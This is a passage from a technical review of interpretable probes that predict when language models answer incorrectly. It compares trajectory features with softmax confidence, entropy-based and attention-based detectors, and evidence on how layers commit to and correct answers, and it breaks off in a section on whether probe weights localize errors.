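For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluSum, the larger probe scores 13.0. A perfect ranking would score at least as well, so the error rate r is at most about 46.5 percent, and a random ranking would score at most 46.5. The MSP scores 42.2. Because the larger probe is surely not perfect, the true error rate is probably lower than 46.5 percent, and the MSP may well be no better than chance.

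Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 14 chat models predicts correctness on five multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The average AUROC was 0.71 for Llama 3 8B, 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models generally had more informative MSPs (a correlation of 0.83). HaluSum is an exception, since the MSP does badly there even for strong models. For Qwen2.5-72B, it scores 25.6 on HaluSum and 7.3 on MMLU.

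One possible reason is the prompt. Ye and colleagues found that the models were sensitive to wording, so they averaged over three prompts and included one to five solved examples. Eusebi and colleagues used only the plainest of these prompts, with no examples. A better prompt might have improved the MSP and would have taken less work than a probe.

Another possible reason is that models favor certain answer letters. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) corrects for this by dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter, estimated from a few unlabelled questions. Eusebi and colleagues did not test a corrected MSP or train a small classifier on the four letter probabilities. Such a classifier would be the fairest baseline, because the probe learns from 8,000 labelled answers while the MSP uses no labels. For example, if a model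 answers A whenever it is unsure, a classifier trained on the same labels could learn that its A answers are often wrong. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain requires looking inside the model.

Some of the probe's advantage over the maximum softmax probability (MSP) probably comes from information that the MSP lacks. When Eusebi and colleagues grouped the answers by MSP, the probe ranked errors better than the MSP within nearly every group. They also point out that the MSP's AUROC was only 0.5 to 0.6 in all but the most confident group. However, answers in the same group have almost the same MSP, and even an excellent score would look weak if answers were grouped by that score. The probe's own success within the groups is better evidence that it uses additional information, because differences in MSP are too small there to explain it.

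The probe is also more reliable than MSP for anyone who wants only the safest answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the error rate among the answers with the highest MSP jumped on all five datasets. With the probe's ranking, the error rate rose smoothly from zero and stayed low until the system was answering 50 to 60 percent of the questions. AURC gives the most confident errors extra weight, so these jumps account for part of the probe's lead.

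### How close it comes to the larger probe

Eusebi and colleagues report that the compact probe "matches or outperforms" the larger one in 24 cases. Their full table shows that this allows a margin of one point:

| Compact probe compared with larger probe | Cases |
|---|---|
| Better | 9 |
| Equal | 1 |
| Worse by less than 1 point | 14 |
| Worse by 1 to 2 points | 6 |
| Worse by more than 2 points | 15 |

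A one-point margin is lenient when all scores are low. On HellaSwag with Qwen2.5-7B, the compact probe scores 6.59 and the larger one 5.96, which counts as a match even though the compact probe's score is 11 percent higher.

The 15 clear losses are all nine HaluSum cases, five of the nine HaluDial cases and one HellaSwag case. The widest gap is for DeepSeek-7B on HaluSum, where the MSP scores 43.6, the compact probe 29.3 and the larger probe 14.8. The compact probe achieves only about half of the larger probe's improvement over the MSP in that case. Most of the compact probe's gains over the MSP come from the same datasets where it falls furthest behind the larger probe.

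The compact probe beats the larger probe in nine cases, but it receives the MSP as an input and the larger probe does not. Without the MSP, the trajectory features beat the larger probe in only two of the 45 cases. The larger probe also isn't a true upper limit, since a network trained on 8,000 answers can do worse than a simpler probe, and a better-trained network might do better.

The comparison also changes both the features and the type of probe. The larger probe is non-linear and uses hidden states, while the compact one is linear and uses trajectory features. Eusebi and colleagues don't include a sparse linear probe on the hidden states, which would separate the two effects.

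### Does the path add anything to a snapshot?

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, made a comparison of this kind. They also describe how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, but they do it with linear regression. For each entry of the hidden state at each layer, they fit one regression on questions that the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. Both predict how much the entry will change, given the hidden state at the previous layer. For a new answer, they compute

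log [ p(change | previous state, right) / p(change | previous state, wrong) ]

Suppose the first regression predicts a change of 0.2 and the second predicts 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the actual change is 0.7, the log ratio is −1.33, so this change is about 3.8 times as likely under the second regression, the one for wrong answers, as under the first.

Llama-3.1-8B has about 127,000 such ratios. The researchers keep the 100 that best separate right from wrong answers, and an elastic-net logistic regression combines them. They fitted the layer regressions on about 100,000 MMLU training questions and evaluated the result on 14,042 test questions by cross-validation. They compared it with the same sparse regression on raw hidden-state entries, and with a simpler version of the ratios that ignores the previous layer. The table gives AUROC, with each method's score combined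 with the MSP:

| Model | MSP alone | Raw hidden states | Layer-to-layer regressions | Ignoring the previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 | 0.8121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 | 0.8289 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7947 | 0.7948 | 0.7964 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 | 0.7725 |

Raw hidden states produce the same large rise for Qwen3-8B, from 0.650 to 0.829, as the regressions do. For every model, the scores from the regressions and the raw states differ by less than 0.001, well within the variation between test folds. On Llama, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.97. Ignoring the previous layer does not make the predictions worse either. A sparse probe can therefore be compact and accurate without describing how one layer leads to the next.

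As in the results of Eusebi and colleagues, the large gain appears where the MSP fails. For Llama, the gain is only 0.003, and without the MSP the regressions are slightly worse than the MSP alone (0.807). For Qwen3-8B, a standard recalibration method lowered the MSP's calibration error from 0.258 to 0.013, the best value of any method for that model, but did not improve the MSP's poor ranking.

Dakhmouche and colleagues also tested open-ended trivia questions, where the model answered and then judged its own answer. A sparse probe reached 0.87 to 0.90 on the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. This probe, which gave their strongest result, uses the activations directly instead of the more elaborate features from the layer-to-layer regressions.

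*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) includes a similar comparison in its test of 22 detection methods. One of them, DRIFT, uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. Its AUROC on freely generated answers was within 0.004 of that of Azaria and Mitchell's method, which reads a single layer. So far, there is little evidence that changes across layers predict errors better than the hidden state at one well-chosen layer, so the case for trajectory features must rest on how easy they are to interpret.

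### Entropy and attention as compact features

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds a compact probe from the uncertainty of the model's predictions at each layer. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector, a technique called the logit lens, to get provisional probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and then computes their entropy. It does this for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer, so a model with 28 layers yields 84 features. Unlike the eleven trajectory features, these cover attention.

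Yang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 answers from each of four question-answering datasets, half of them correct. The main baseline was the ICR Probe of Zhang and colleagues, which also has one score per layer. The average AUROC was:

| Features and probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.788 |
| Residual-stream entropy only, linear | 0.814 |
| All three entropies, linear | 0.878 |
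| All three entropies, neural network | 0.909 |

The linear version beats ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Repeating the residual-stream entropy three times to match the number of features doesn't improve the results, so the attention and MLP entropies add information. The neural network's advantage over the linear probe is less certain, because in the paper's control experiments the same network on the same features averages only 0.869, below the linear probe. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

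*LLM Microscope* (2025) also supports measuring entropy at several layers. It found that entropy at the final layer was among the most useful features for predicting whether an answer was correct. But classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than classifiers that used only the final layer, on both TriviaQA and MMLU.

In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) predict errors from attention weights alone. An attention sink is a token that later tokens attend to heavily although it carries little meaning, such as punctuation or the marker at the start of the text. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which compute their own weights. For each head, the researchers average the attention each token receives from later tokens and keep the few highest averages. A logistic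 regression on these values predicts whether the answer is wrong.

The evaluation covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of general questions and mathematics. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4.1 judged most of them. The method reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.90 and was the best in 23 of 28 cases, but usually by a small margin. On NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it scored 0.758 and the next-best method scored 0.754, while the standard deviation across folds was 0.016. All six baselines also use attention, so the results don't show how the method compares with the MSP or with a probe on hidden states.

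This detector's accuracy results come from an ordinary logistic regression, often with 50 or 100 values per head, which means tens of thousands of inputs. To study the weights, Binkowski and colleagues use a sparse version with an L1 penalty, which keeps only 1 to 4 percent of its features, such as 38 of 6,720 for Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics. They report that the sparse version performs comparably and that using only a few values per head is nearly as good, so a compact detector seems feasible.

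### Random features and clues in the text

As with the H-neurons, accurate prediction from a small set of features does not mean the set is special, because many other sets may do as well. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using sparse autoencoder features from two small Gemma models on eight multiple-choice datasets. They adapted a method that selects 100 features for their influence on the answer and trains an L1 probe on them. The probe's average AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.761 for 100 random active features.

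Many of the selected features also track things other than error. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each feature on how strongly it depends on the correct letter, the prompt template, the order of the options and the text of the question, and flagged any feature in the top fifth on at least one score. Of the features that the adapted method used, 95.5 percent were flagged in every setting where it selected them. The test is strict, since it would flag 59 percent of features in a single setting by chance if the four scores were independent, but 95.5 percent is still far above chance.

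Text can be an even bigger shortcut when researchers supply the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined HaluEval, a collection whose hallucinated answers come from ChatGPT. On its question-answering part, a score based only on word overlap between the hallucinated and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The score needs both texts, so it can't be used as a detector in practice, but it shows how strongly wording can indicate which answers are hallucinated. The models in TriLens also read prepared answers, including some from HaluEval, so part of its high accuracy may reflect the wording of those answers.

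HaluDial and HaluSum also come from HaluEval. In HaluSum, the model is given the summary published with the article and one that ChatGPT altered or invented. If the hidden states at the last token encode which style of summary the model chose, a probe could predict errors from style alone. This might explain why the larger probe does so well on HaluSum while the MSP fails. A classifier given only the text of the chosen option would test this guess, but Eusebi and colleagues don't report one.

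Most of the 22 methods did little better than chance on freely generated answers, which avoid the problem of prepared ones. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, only the two supervised probes on upper-layer hidden states did well consistently, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. On RAGTruth, which tests whether replies are faithful to source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

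Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who call RAGTruth unsolved, used only 500 of its examples. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained on the dataset's training split and reached 0.894. Its probe uses the hidden states of a second model that is given the finished reply, so detecting unfaithful replies may not require access to the model that wrote them. Part of the 0.894 comes from differences between tasks and between the models that wrote the replies. The average over tasks is 0.859.

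*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often predicts hallucinations as well as more complex methods do. In *Grounding Probes*, length alone scored 0.664, and comparing only replies of similar length lowered the probe's score slightly, to 0.881. Answer length can't explain the results of Eusebi and colleagues, because every answer in their multiple-choice design is a single letter.

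### What compactness buys

All these probes need only one run of the model, whereas semantic entropy needs about ten. They need only one because they read the model's internal activity, so a probe on all the hidden states has the same advantage, and even a large probe adds little computation. Compact probes mainly save storage and training time, since they need only a few hundred numbers for each answer.

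Compact features can still take a lot of computation. For Llama-3-8B, TriLens applies the output step 96 times at each token it reads. By a rough count, this takes about 50 billion multiplications, six times as many as the model needs to process the token. The attention-sink detector needs the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations of attention never store. The trajectory features take the least computation of the three because they require only sums and cosines of vectors the model has already computed.

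The stronger argument for a compact probe is that a person can inspect it. An auditor can read a few hundred weights on named quantities, but not a network that mixes thousands of hidden-state entries. The compact probe does no worse on average than the larger one on MMLU, but on HaluSum its AURC is 17.4 instead of 10.8, so someone who uses it to decide which answers to accept would let through considerably more errors.

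Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, and from answers that are a single letter or a short phrase. Outside researchers cannot probe a closed model, though its developer could. The nine models in the trajectory experiment were all available by the end of 2024, and they answered without reasoning first. Work on longer text has begun. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to flag invented names and other details in long replies. Errors can occur at many points in such replies, so a probe that reads only the token before a single answer would miss most of them.

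## What the weights say about contradiction and early commitment

Eusebi and colleagues use their compact probe to explain errors as well as predict them. They say the weights show which layers commit to an answer too early and which contradict what earlier layers computed. But a weight measures only how one geometric quantity relates to error when the others stay the same, so "commitment" and "contradiction" are interpretations of that relation. Both can be tested using other research on how answers develop across layers.

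### Reading a coefficient map

A coefficient map has one row for each feature and one column for each stretch of the network, from depth 0 at the first layer to depth 1 at the last. A positive weight means that a higher value of the feature at that depth raises the estimated chance of error, and a negative weight means that a higher value lowers that chance. Eusebi and colleagues draw two maps for each dataset, one for the features and one for the features multiplied by the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

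A negative weight on update-state alignment means that, other things being equal, an answer with an alignment of 0.3 gets a higher estimated chance of error than one with 0.5. Both updates still reinforce the running state, so the negative weight does not mean that updates contradict that state when the model is wrong.

The size of a weight is hard to interpret without knowing how much its feature varies. If an update's cosine with the endpoint lies between −0.3 and 0.3, its orthogonal mass fraction lies between 0.95 and 1. A weight of 5 on that fraction can then change the probe's sum by at most 0.23, while a weight of 1 on the cosine can change it by up to 0.6. On a map of the weights, the fraction would look far more important than the cosine even though it affects the sum less. Rescaling all features to the same spread before training removes this problem, but the paper's list of fitting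 details doesn't mention that step.

Each cell shows the median weight for a range of depths, apparently a tenth of the network. Qwen2.5-14B, the model in the published maps, has 48 layers, so a cell covers about five. If the weights in those five layers are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, the median is 0 and the cell is blank. The maps therefore show broad patterns but can hide a strong weight on a single layer, which sparse probes often produce. The colors are scaled to each dataset's largest weights, so the same shade on two maps can stand for different weights.

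To interpret a feature, a reader has to combine its own weight with the weight on its product with the MSP. This effective weight changes with the model's confidence and can change sign, so a feature may indicate error only when the model is unsure. Across the nine models, roughly half of the total weight is on products. Only the depth features (relative update magnitude and cumulative path fraction) have most of their weight on the features themselves, so they are the easiest to interpret from the first map alone.

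### The maps for HaluSum and CosmosQA

On HaluSum, where the model has to choose the right summary of a news article, the weight concentrates in the last quarter of the network. These are the weights that Eusebi and colleagues single out:

| Feature | Depth | Sign | The estimated chance of error rises when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative update magnitude | Last quarter | + | the update is long |
| Consecutive cosine | Last quarter | + | the update continues in the direction of the one before |
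| Cumulative path fraction | Near the output | + | more of the path lies before this point |
| Update-state alignment | Last quarter | − | the update agrees less with the sum of earlier updates |
| Cumulative coherence | Last quarter | − | the path so far is less direct |
| Direction to final | 0.5 to 0.6 | − | the running state points less towards the endpoint |

They conclude that the model commits prematurely and that a large late update then breaks with the running state. The weights in the last quarter mostly fit the second half of that description, except for the weight on cumulative path fraction. With four updates of equal length, cumulative path fraction at layer 3 is 0.75. If the last update is three times as long, the value drops to 0.5, and with a positive weight this drop lowers the estimated chance of error. A long update in the last layers therefore has two opposite effects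 on the probe's sum, and a map with five layers per cell can't show which is larger.

The probe behind the HaluSum map at least predicts errors better than the MSP does. For this model, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, times 100) falls from 26.1 with the MSP to 9.9 with the probe, and the trajectory features do equally well without the MSP.

On CosmosQA, which tests inferences about what everyday stories leave unstated, the weights are spread across all depths of the network. The largest is a positive weight on orthogonal mass fraction at depth 0.5 to 0.6, and Eusebi and colleagues infer from it that wrong answers drift sideways halfway through the network. However, that weight may be large simply because the feature varies so little. The probe also improves only slightly on the MSP, with an AURC of 2.24 compared with 2.40, and the trajectory features alone do worse than the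 MSP, at 2.56.

Direction to final and two other endpoint features also stand out near the output in the CosmosQA map of products. The running state there is almost the same as the endpoint, so the product for direction to final nearly equals the MSP. Its cell in the map may show only that the probe uses the model's ordinary confidence.

### Comparing answers with equal confidence

Eusebi and colleagues compare two of Qwen2.5-14B's answers to MMLU exam questions to show that paths differ even when confidence doesn't. Both answers have an MSP of about 0.97, but one is right and the other is wrong. The researchers express each feature as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that layer.

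In the first 30 percent of the network, the wrong answer's running state already points unusually strongly towards its endpoint, with a z-score of about 3. The right answer shows no such early alignment. The right answer covers more of its path than average in the first half of the network, while the wrong answer covers more in the second half, where its path is also unusually straight.

This pair is the paper's clearest example of early commitment, but it is only one pair, and the paper does not explain how it was chosen. If a feature follows a normal distribution, more than a dozen of 10,000 answers will have a z-score above 3 at any given layer, and many of those answers could be right. The probe's overall AURC for this model on MMLU is 10.9, compared with 11.1 for the MSP, which suggests that such differences are of little use. The wrong answer's straight late path also conflicts with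 the HaluSum map, where a straighter path lowers the estimated chance of error.

A second comparison uses 100 pairs of answers from Llama-3.2-3B on each of two datasets, HaluSum and HaluDial (choosing the right reply in a dialogue). The researchers took the 30 percent of answers with the highest MSP and paired errors with correct answers whose MSP was within 0.02. They kept only pairs in which the probe classified both answers correctly, then selected the 100 with the largest gap in estimated error probability. For each feature and depth, they multiplied the difference between the two answers by the effective weight at their shared confidence. If the feature differs by 0.3 and the effective weight is 2, the contribution is 0.6, which raises the odds of an error by 82 percent.

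These contributions are more informative than weights alone because they reflect how much each feature varies. On both datasets, they are largest in the second half of the network. Relative update magnitude contributes most, from the middle onwards on HaluSum and only near the output on HaluDial. Update-state alignment near the output also matters on HaluSum. On HaluDial, the cosine between update and endpoint matters at depth 0.7 to 0.85.

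However, the selection guarantees some large contributions, because the researchers picked the pairs with the widest gaps between the two answers on the probe's scale, and the contributions of all the cells add up to that gap. The comparison shows what the probe relies on when it succeeds, but not how often the model processes confident errors differently from confident correct answers. Matching on the MSP also controls for little, since Llama-3.2-3B's MSP is a poor guide to correctness on these datasets, with an AURC of about 50 on both.

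The researchers averaged absolute values, so the averages also leave out the direction of each effect. If a long update raises the estimate by 1 in half the pairs and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is 1, even though the feature has no consistent relation to error. A signed average over all confident pairs, including those the probe got wrong, would be a much stronger test.

### Do wrong answers commit too early?

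Eusebi and colleagues describe HaluSum errors as "premature endpoint commitment in the first half of the network", followed by the late reversal. Yet they also report the negative weight on direction to final at depth 0.5 to 0.6, and note that trajectories which align with their endpoint earlier are less prone to error. They mention no weight from the first half of the HaluSum map that points the other way. Their evidence on early alignment is as follows:

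| Evidence | Early alignment goes with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two MMLU answers, Qwen2.5-14B | The wrong answer | A single pair |
| HaluSum map, depth 0.5 to 0.6, Qwen2.5-14B | Right answers | One weight among many correlated features |
| 100 pairs per dataset, Llama-3.2-3B | Unclear, since the largest differences come later | Selected by the probe, without signs |

Another difficulty for the description is that the negative weight at mid-depth and the weights in the last quarter may reflect the same late event. The endpoint includes the later updates, so a large late reversal moves it away from the earlier states and makes early alignment with it less likely.

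Perhaps the model commits early to one answer and then switches to another. Direction to final can't detect this, because it compares each state only with the final one. Detecting it would require reading a provisional answer from each layer, which Eusebi and colleagues don't do.

A late switch between answers would not be a reliable sign of error anyway. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) read models' provisional answers on 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in one word, such as a negation, that flips the right answer. The models' final answers were right at least 97 percent of the time, but their middle layers often favored the wrong one. Copying a middle-layer state that favored the wrong answer into a neutral prompt pushed the model towards the wrong word. Removing the contributions of the last 15 percent of layers in Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy only from 98 to 95 percent. But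 it changed 11 percent of the answers where the middle layers' preference for the wrong answer was strongest, and none where it was weakest.

In these cases the late reversal corrects the answer. The effect appears in Qwen2.5-14B, the model used for the coefficient maps, but is much weaker in Llama-3-8B. Deng used artificial text pairs, so late corrections may be rarer on ordinary exam questions.

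If the running state points towards its endpoint early on in a multiple-choice question, this may mean only that the model is going to reply with a letter, not that it has chosen which one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tracked provisional answers to MMLU questions in four older models. In roughly the first half of the network, the letters A to D rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking, and only the later layers chose between them. The researchers checked this by copying hidden states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the states were copied in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied in a later one.

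The choice may also start to form before the trajectory begins. Wong and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B, a linear probe can already detect the winning option at the line break after the last option, several tokens before the position where the trajectory probe is applied. But altering that signal directly hardly changed the model's answer, so the probe may be detecting a preference before the choice is final.

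Other measurements of timing do not suggest that wrong answers settle unusually early. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write several lines before giving a verdict on a sum. At every token they computed how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no", and counted the preference as settled once it stayed on the eventual verdict with at least 88 percent probability. On one task the model got 10 of 64 verdicts wrong, and 8 of these had settled before the verdict appeared, on average 19 tokens ahead. The average for the whole task was 31 tokens, so these wrong verdicts settled later than average. The study measured timing across tokens rather than layers, but it shows that a model can be committed to a right or wrong answer well before giving it.

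*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) finds nearly the opposite of premature commitment. It counts how many of the 28 attention heads in each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model favor each answer option. When the final answer was right, 22 heads favored it at about 80 percent of the model's depth. When it was wrong, no more than about half of the heads favored any one option after 65 percent of the depth. These errors look like a failure to settle on an option, which would also fit the negative weight on direction to final in the HaluSum map.

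### An easy fact and a memorized misconception

Suppose a model is asked which planet is closest to the Sun and which human-made structure is visible from the Moon. It answers "Mercury" and "the Great Wall of China". The second answer is wrong, because no human-made structure is visible from the Moon, but it appears in the training texts almost as often as the first. In both cases, the running state turns towards its endpoint in the first layers, later updates reinforce that direction, and the MSP is high. If the two paths have the same shape, any probe that uses only the shape and the MSP must assign both answers the same probability of error.

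Early commitment is a fault only if the model lacks good grounds for the answer, and none of the eleven features measures whether it does. The features also don't identify the answer, because they depend only on the lengths of the updates and the angles between them. Rotating the whole trajectory in the model's vector space would leave all eleven unchanged at every layer, so a trajectory towards "Mercury" can have the same features as one towards "Venus".

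Early alignment can still help predict errors, but whether it is a sign of a correct or a wrong answer depends on the questions. Suppose 100 answers settle early, of which 90 are easy facts and 10 are misconceptions, so their error rate is 10 percent. If answers that settle late are wrong 40 percent of the time, a probe will learn to associate early alignment with correct answers. On a dataset designed around popular myths, 70 of the 100 might be misconceptions, and a probe trained on it would learn the reverse, even though the language model processes each question the same way.

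*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that memorized errors resemble facts inside the model. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", and then give the wrong birthplace, also Chicago, because of the same strong association. To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the last token. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the name. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 questions, and 1,406 of them were of this kind.

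Existing detectors separated the associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for relying on the name as much as correct answers do, which explains some of the similarity between the two groups. But disrupting the hidden states at the name and at the last token also affected both groups in similar ways, and those disruptions weren't used to define the groups. Cheang and colleagues didn't test trajectory features, but a detector that relies on how quickly an answer settles would probably have the same difficulty, since it would mostly detect whether the model is recalling something familiar.

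### Layers routinely contradict each other

Opposition, or "contradiction", between layers is part of normal processing and doesn't by itself mean that something has gone wrong. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of each pair of layers, where a layer's contribution is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. They averaged the results over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text in several languages and of code.

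In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, Qwen2, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo), the cosine between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and occurred on nearly all tokens. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or mildly aligned, so each layer seems to cancel part of what the layer before it wrote.

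Chance can't explain cosines near −0.2 between consecutive layers' contributions at the same token. When Patrawala and colleagues compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token, the cosine averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.2 is about six standard deviations below the average. The same-token cosines also form two separate clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. The researchers therefore count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction.

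The pattern develops during training. Patrawala and colleagues examined three OLMo models, using seven of the many copies that the developers released from different stages of each model's training. In OLMo 7B, adjacent layers showed no consistent opposition after 5 percent of training. Opposition appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent, then grew stronger and spread to more layers. This all happened while the model was learning to predict text, before any training as an assistant. Training would probably reduce the opposition if it were a malfunction.

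An intervention showed that each layer responds directly to the one before. The researchers multiplied a layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before passing it on, and measured how the next layer's output changed. As the factor increased, the next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly, and did so almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often produced something similar to it, especially early in the network.

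They then examined which parts of a contribution the next layer cancels. A layer's response to a small change in its input is approximately linear, so one can find directions in which the layer returns a fixed multiple of its input. A multiple of −1 cancels the input exactly, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 strengthens it by half. Among the fifty directions with the largest shares of the previous layer's contribution, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance, the multiples clustered around −1 and 0.5. Where adjacent layers did not oppose each other, they clustered around 0. The next layer therefore removes some parts of the contribution completely and reinforces others, rather than weakening all of it evenly.

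Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes those that don't fit. They call this "propose-and-reject". For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They present this as a framework and did not test it directly. It fits the evidence well, but so might other accounts, such as that layers write too much and the next layer removes the excess. On either account, an update that contradicts the previous one is often useful.

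### What counts as unusual opposition

These results apply closely to the trajectory features, because Patrawala and colleagues found the same opposition between the MLP outputs of adjacent layers, while attention outputs tended to agree with one another. Seven of the nine models that Eusebi and colleagues tested belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2 or Qwen2.5 series. The other two are from DeepSeek, which was not among the seven families.

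Normal opposition should be strong in some features and weak in others. Suppose that every update has length 1, adjacent updates have a cosine of −0.2, and all other pairs are at right angles. The consecutive cosine is then −0.2 and the curvature 1.2 at every layer. But the sum of the first 20 updates has length √(20 − 2 × 19 × 0.2), or about 3.52, so the cosine between the next update and that sum is −0.2/3.52, or about −0.06. In this model, −0.2 is therefore an ordinary value for the consecutive cosine but would be unusual for the update-state alignment.

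On HaluSum, the two features have weights of opposite sign. The estimated chance of error rises when late updates agree less with the running state, and also when they agree more with the previous update. If propose-and-reject is right, some errors might occur because the model failed to reject a proposal, which is the reverse of an error caused by contradiction. This is speculation from two weights in one model, but it shows why a claim about contradiction needs to specify what an update contradicts.

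Fitting a probe adjusts for the usual level of opposition at each layer. Suppose the consecutive cosine at some layer has a weight of −3 and a typical value of −0.2. This adds 0.6 to the sum for a typical answer, and training can offset it by making the constant 0.6 lower. An answer with a cosine of −0.35 gets 0.45 more than a typical one, which raises its odds of being wrong by 57 percent. Widespread opposition therefore doesn't invalidate the probe's predictions, because they depend on how answers differ from one another, but a person reading the map may mistake ordinary opposition for a fault.

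The adjustment is incomplete for products of a feature and the MSP. If such a product has a weight of 3 and the feature is typically −0.2, it contributes about −0.6 × MSP. That amount varies with the MSP, so the constant can't offset it, and the weight acts partly as a weight on the MSP itself. Subtracting each feature's average before multiplying would prevent this, but the formula Eusebi and colleagues give doesn't include that step.

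The constant also can't account for differences in what is normal from one question to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 11.6 corrections at colons and 7.6 at the word "sustainability", out of 31 pairs of adjacent layers. This difference does not affect the trajectory probe, which always reads at the colon after "Answer". But they also found about one more correction for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text, and HaluSum prompts contain whole news articles of varying length.

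Question difficulty may matter too. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on multi-step relational reasoning. In the Pythia models, layer updates were clearly less aligned with the residual stream when a question needed more steps. Harder questions usually lead to more errors, so a probe could learn that low alignment predicts errors even if, among equally hard questions, the updates are the same for right and wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to questions of similar length and difficulty would show whether unusual opposition is related to the error itself, but Eusebi and colleagues matched their pairs only on confidence.

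## Whether the layers a probe picks out are where the error forms

Eusebi and colleagues write that their probe's coefficients "localize how a model fails, not just whether it does". This could mean that the coefficients show where in the network right and wrong answers look different or, more strongly, where an answer goes wrong. A probe can flag doubtful answers without either claim being true, as long as it predicts errors well. Repairing a model requires the stronger claim to be true, because there is no point in changing a layer where an error only leaves traces.

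The paper doesn't set out an argument for the stronger claim, but such an argument would need four premises:

1. The probe predicts errors on new questions.
2. Its large weights mark the features that carry the signal.
3. A signal at a layer arises at that layer.
4. Changing what that layer does would change whether the answer is wrong.

For the trajectory probe, there is plenty of evidence for the first premise and none so far for the last.

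### Good predictions for the wrong reason

The trajectory probe beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on held-out questions in 41 of 45 cases. But those questions come from the same datasets as the training questions, so the probe may detect something that accompanies errors in those datasets, such as a difficult topic or ChatGPT's writing style. This is a bigger problem for locating errors than for predicting them, because a probe that detects difficulty can still give useful warnings, but the layers where it detects difficulty don't necessarily show where errors form.

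The best reply is to test a probe on the same kind of error in a new setting. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this with addition in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums such as "327+471" and trained several kinds of probe on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict whether the first digit of the model's answer would be right. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to addition steps inside worked solutions to word problems.

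The probes reached about 85 percent accuracy on roughly balanced data, nearly matching probes trained on such steps. They were therefore not relying on the format of the prompt. They could still have relied on difficulty, since some sums are harder than others in both settings. Only comparing right and wrong answers to equally hard sums would rule that out.

### Weights that cancel noise

A linear probe may put a large weight on a feature that has nothing to do with errors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a paper about brain recordings. Suppose feature A is 1 higher when the answer is wrong but also varies with something unrelated, such as prompt length, and feature B reflects only that unrelated factor. The probe can predict errors better by using B to subtract the unrelated variation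 from A, so it may give B a large weight.

| Answer | Error signal | Noise | Feature A (signal + noise) | Feature B (noise) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

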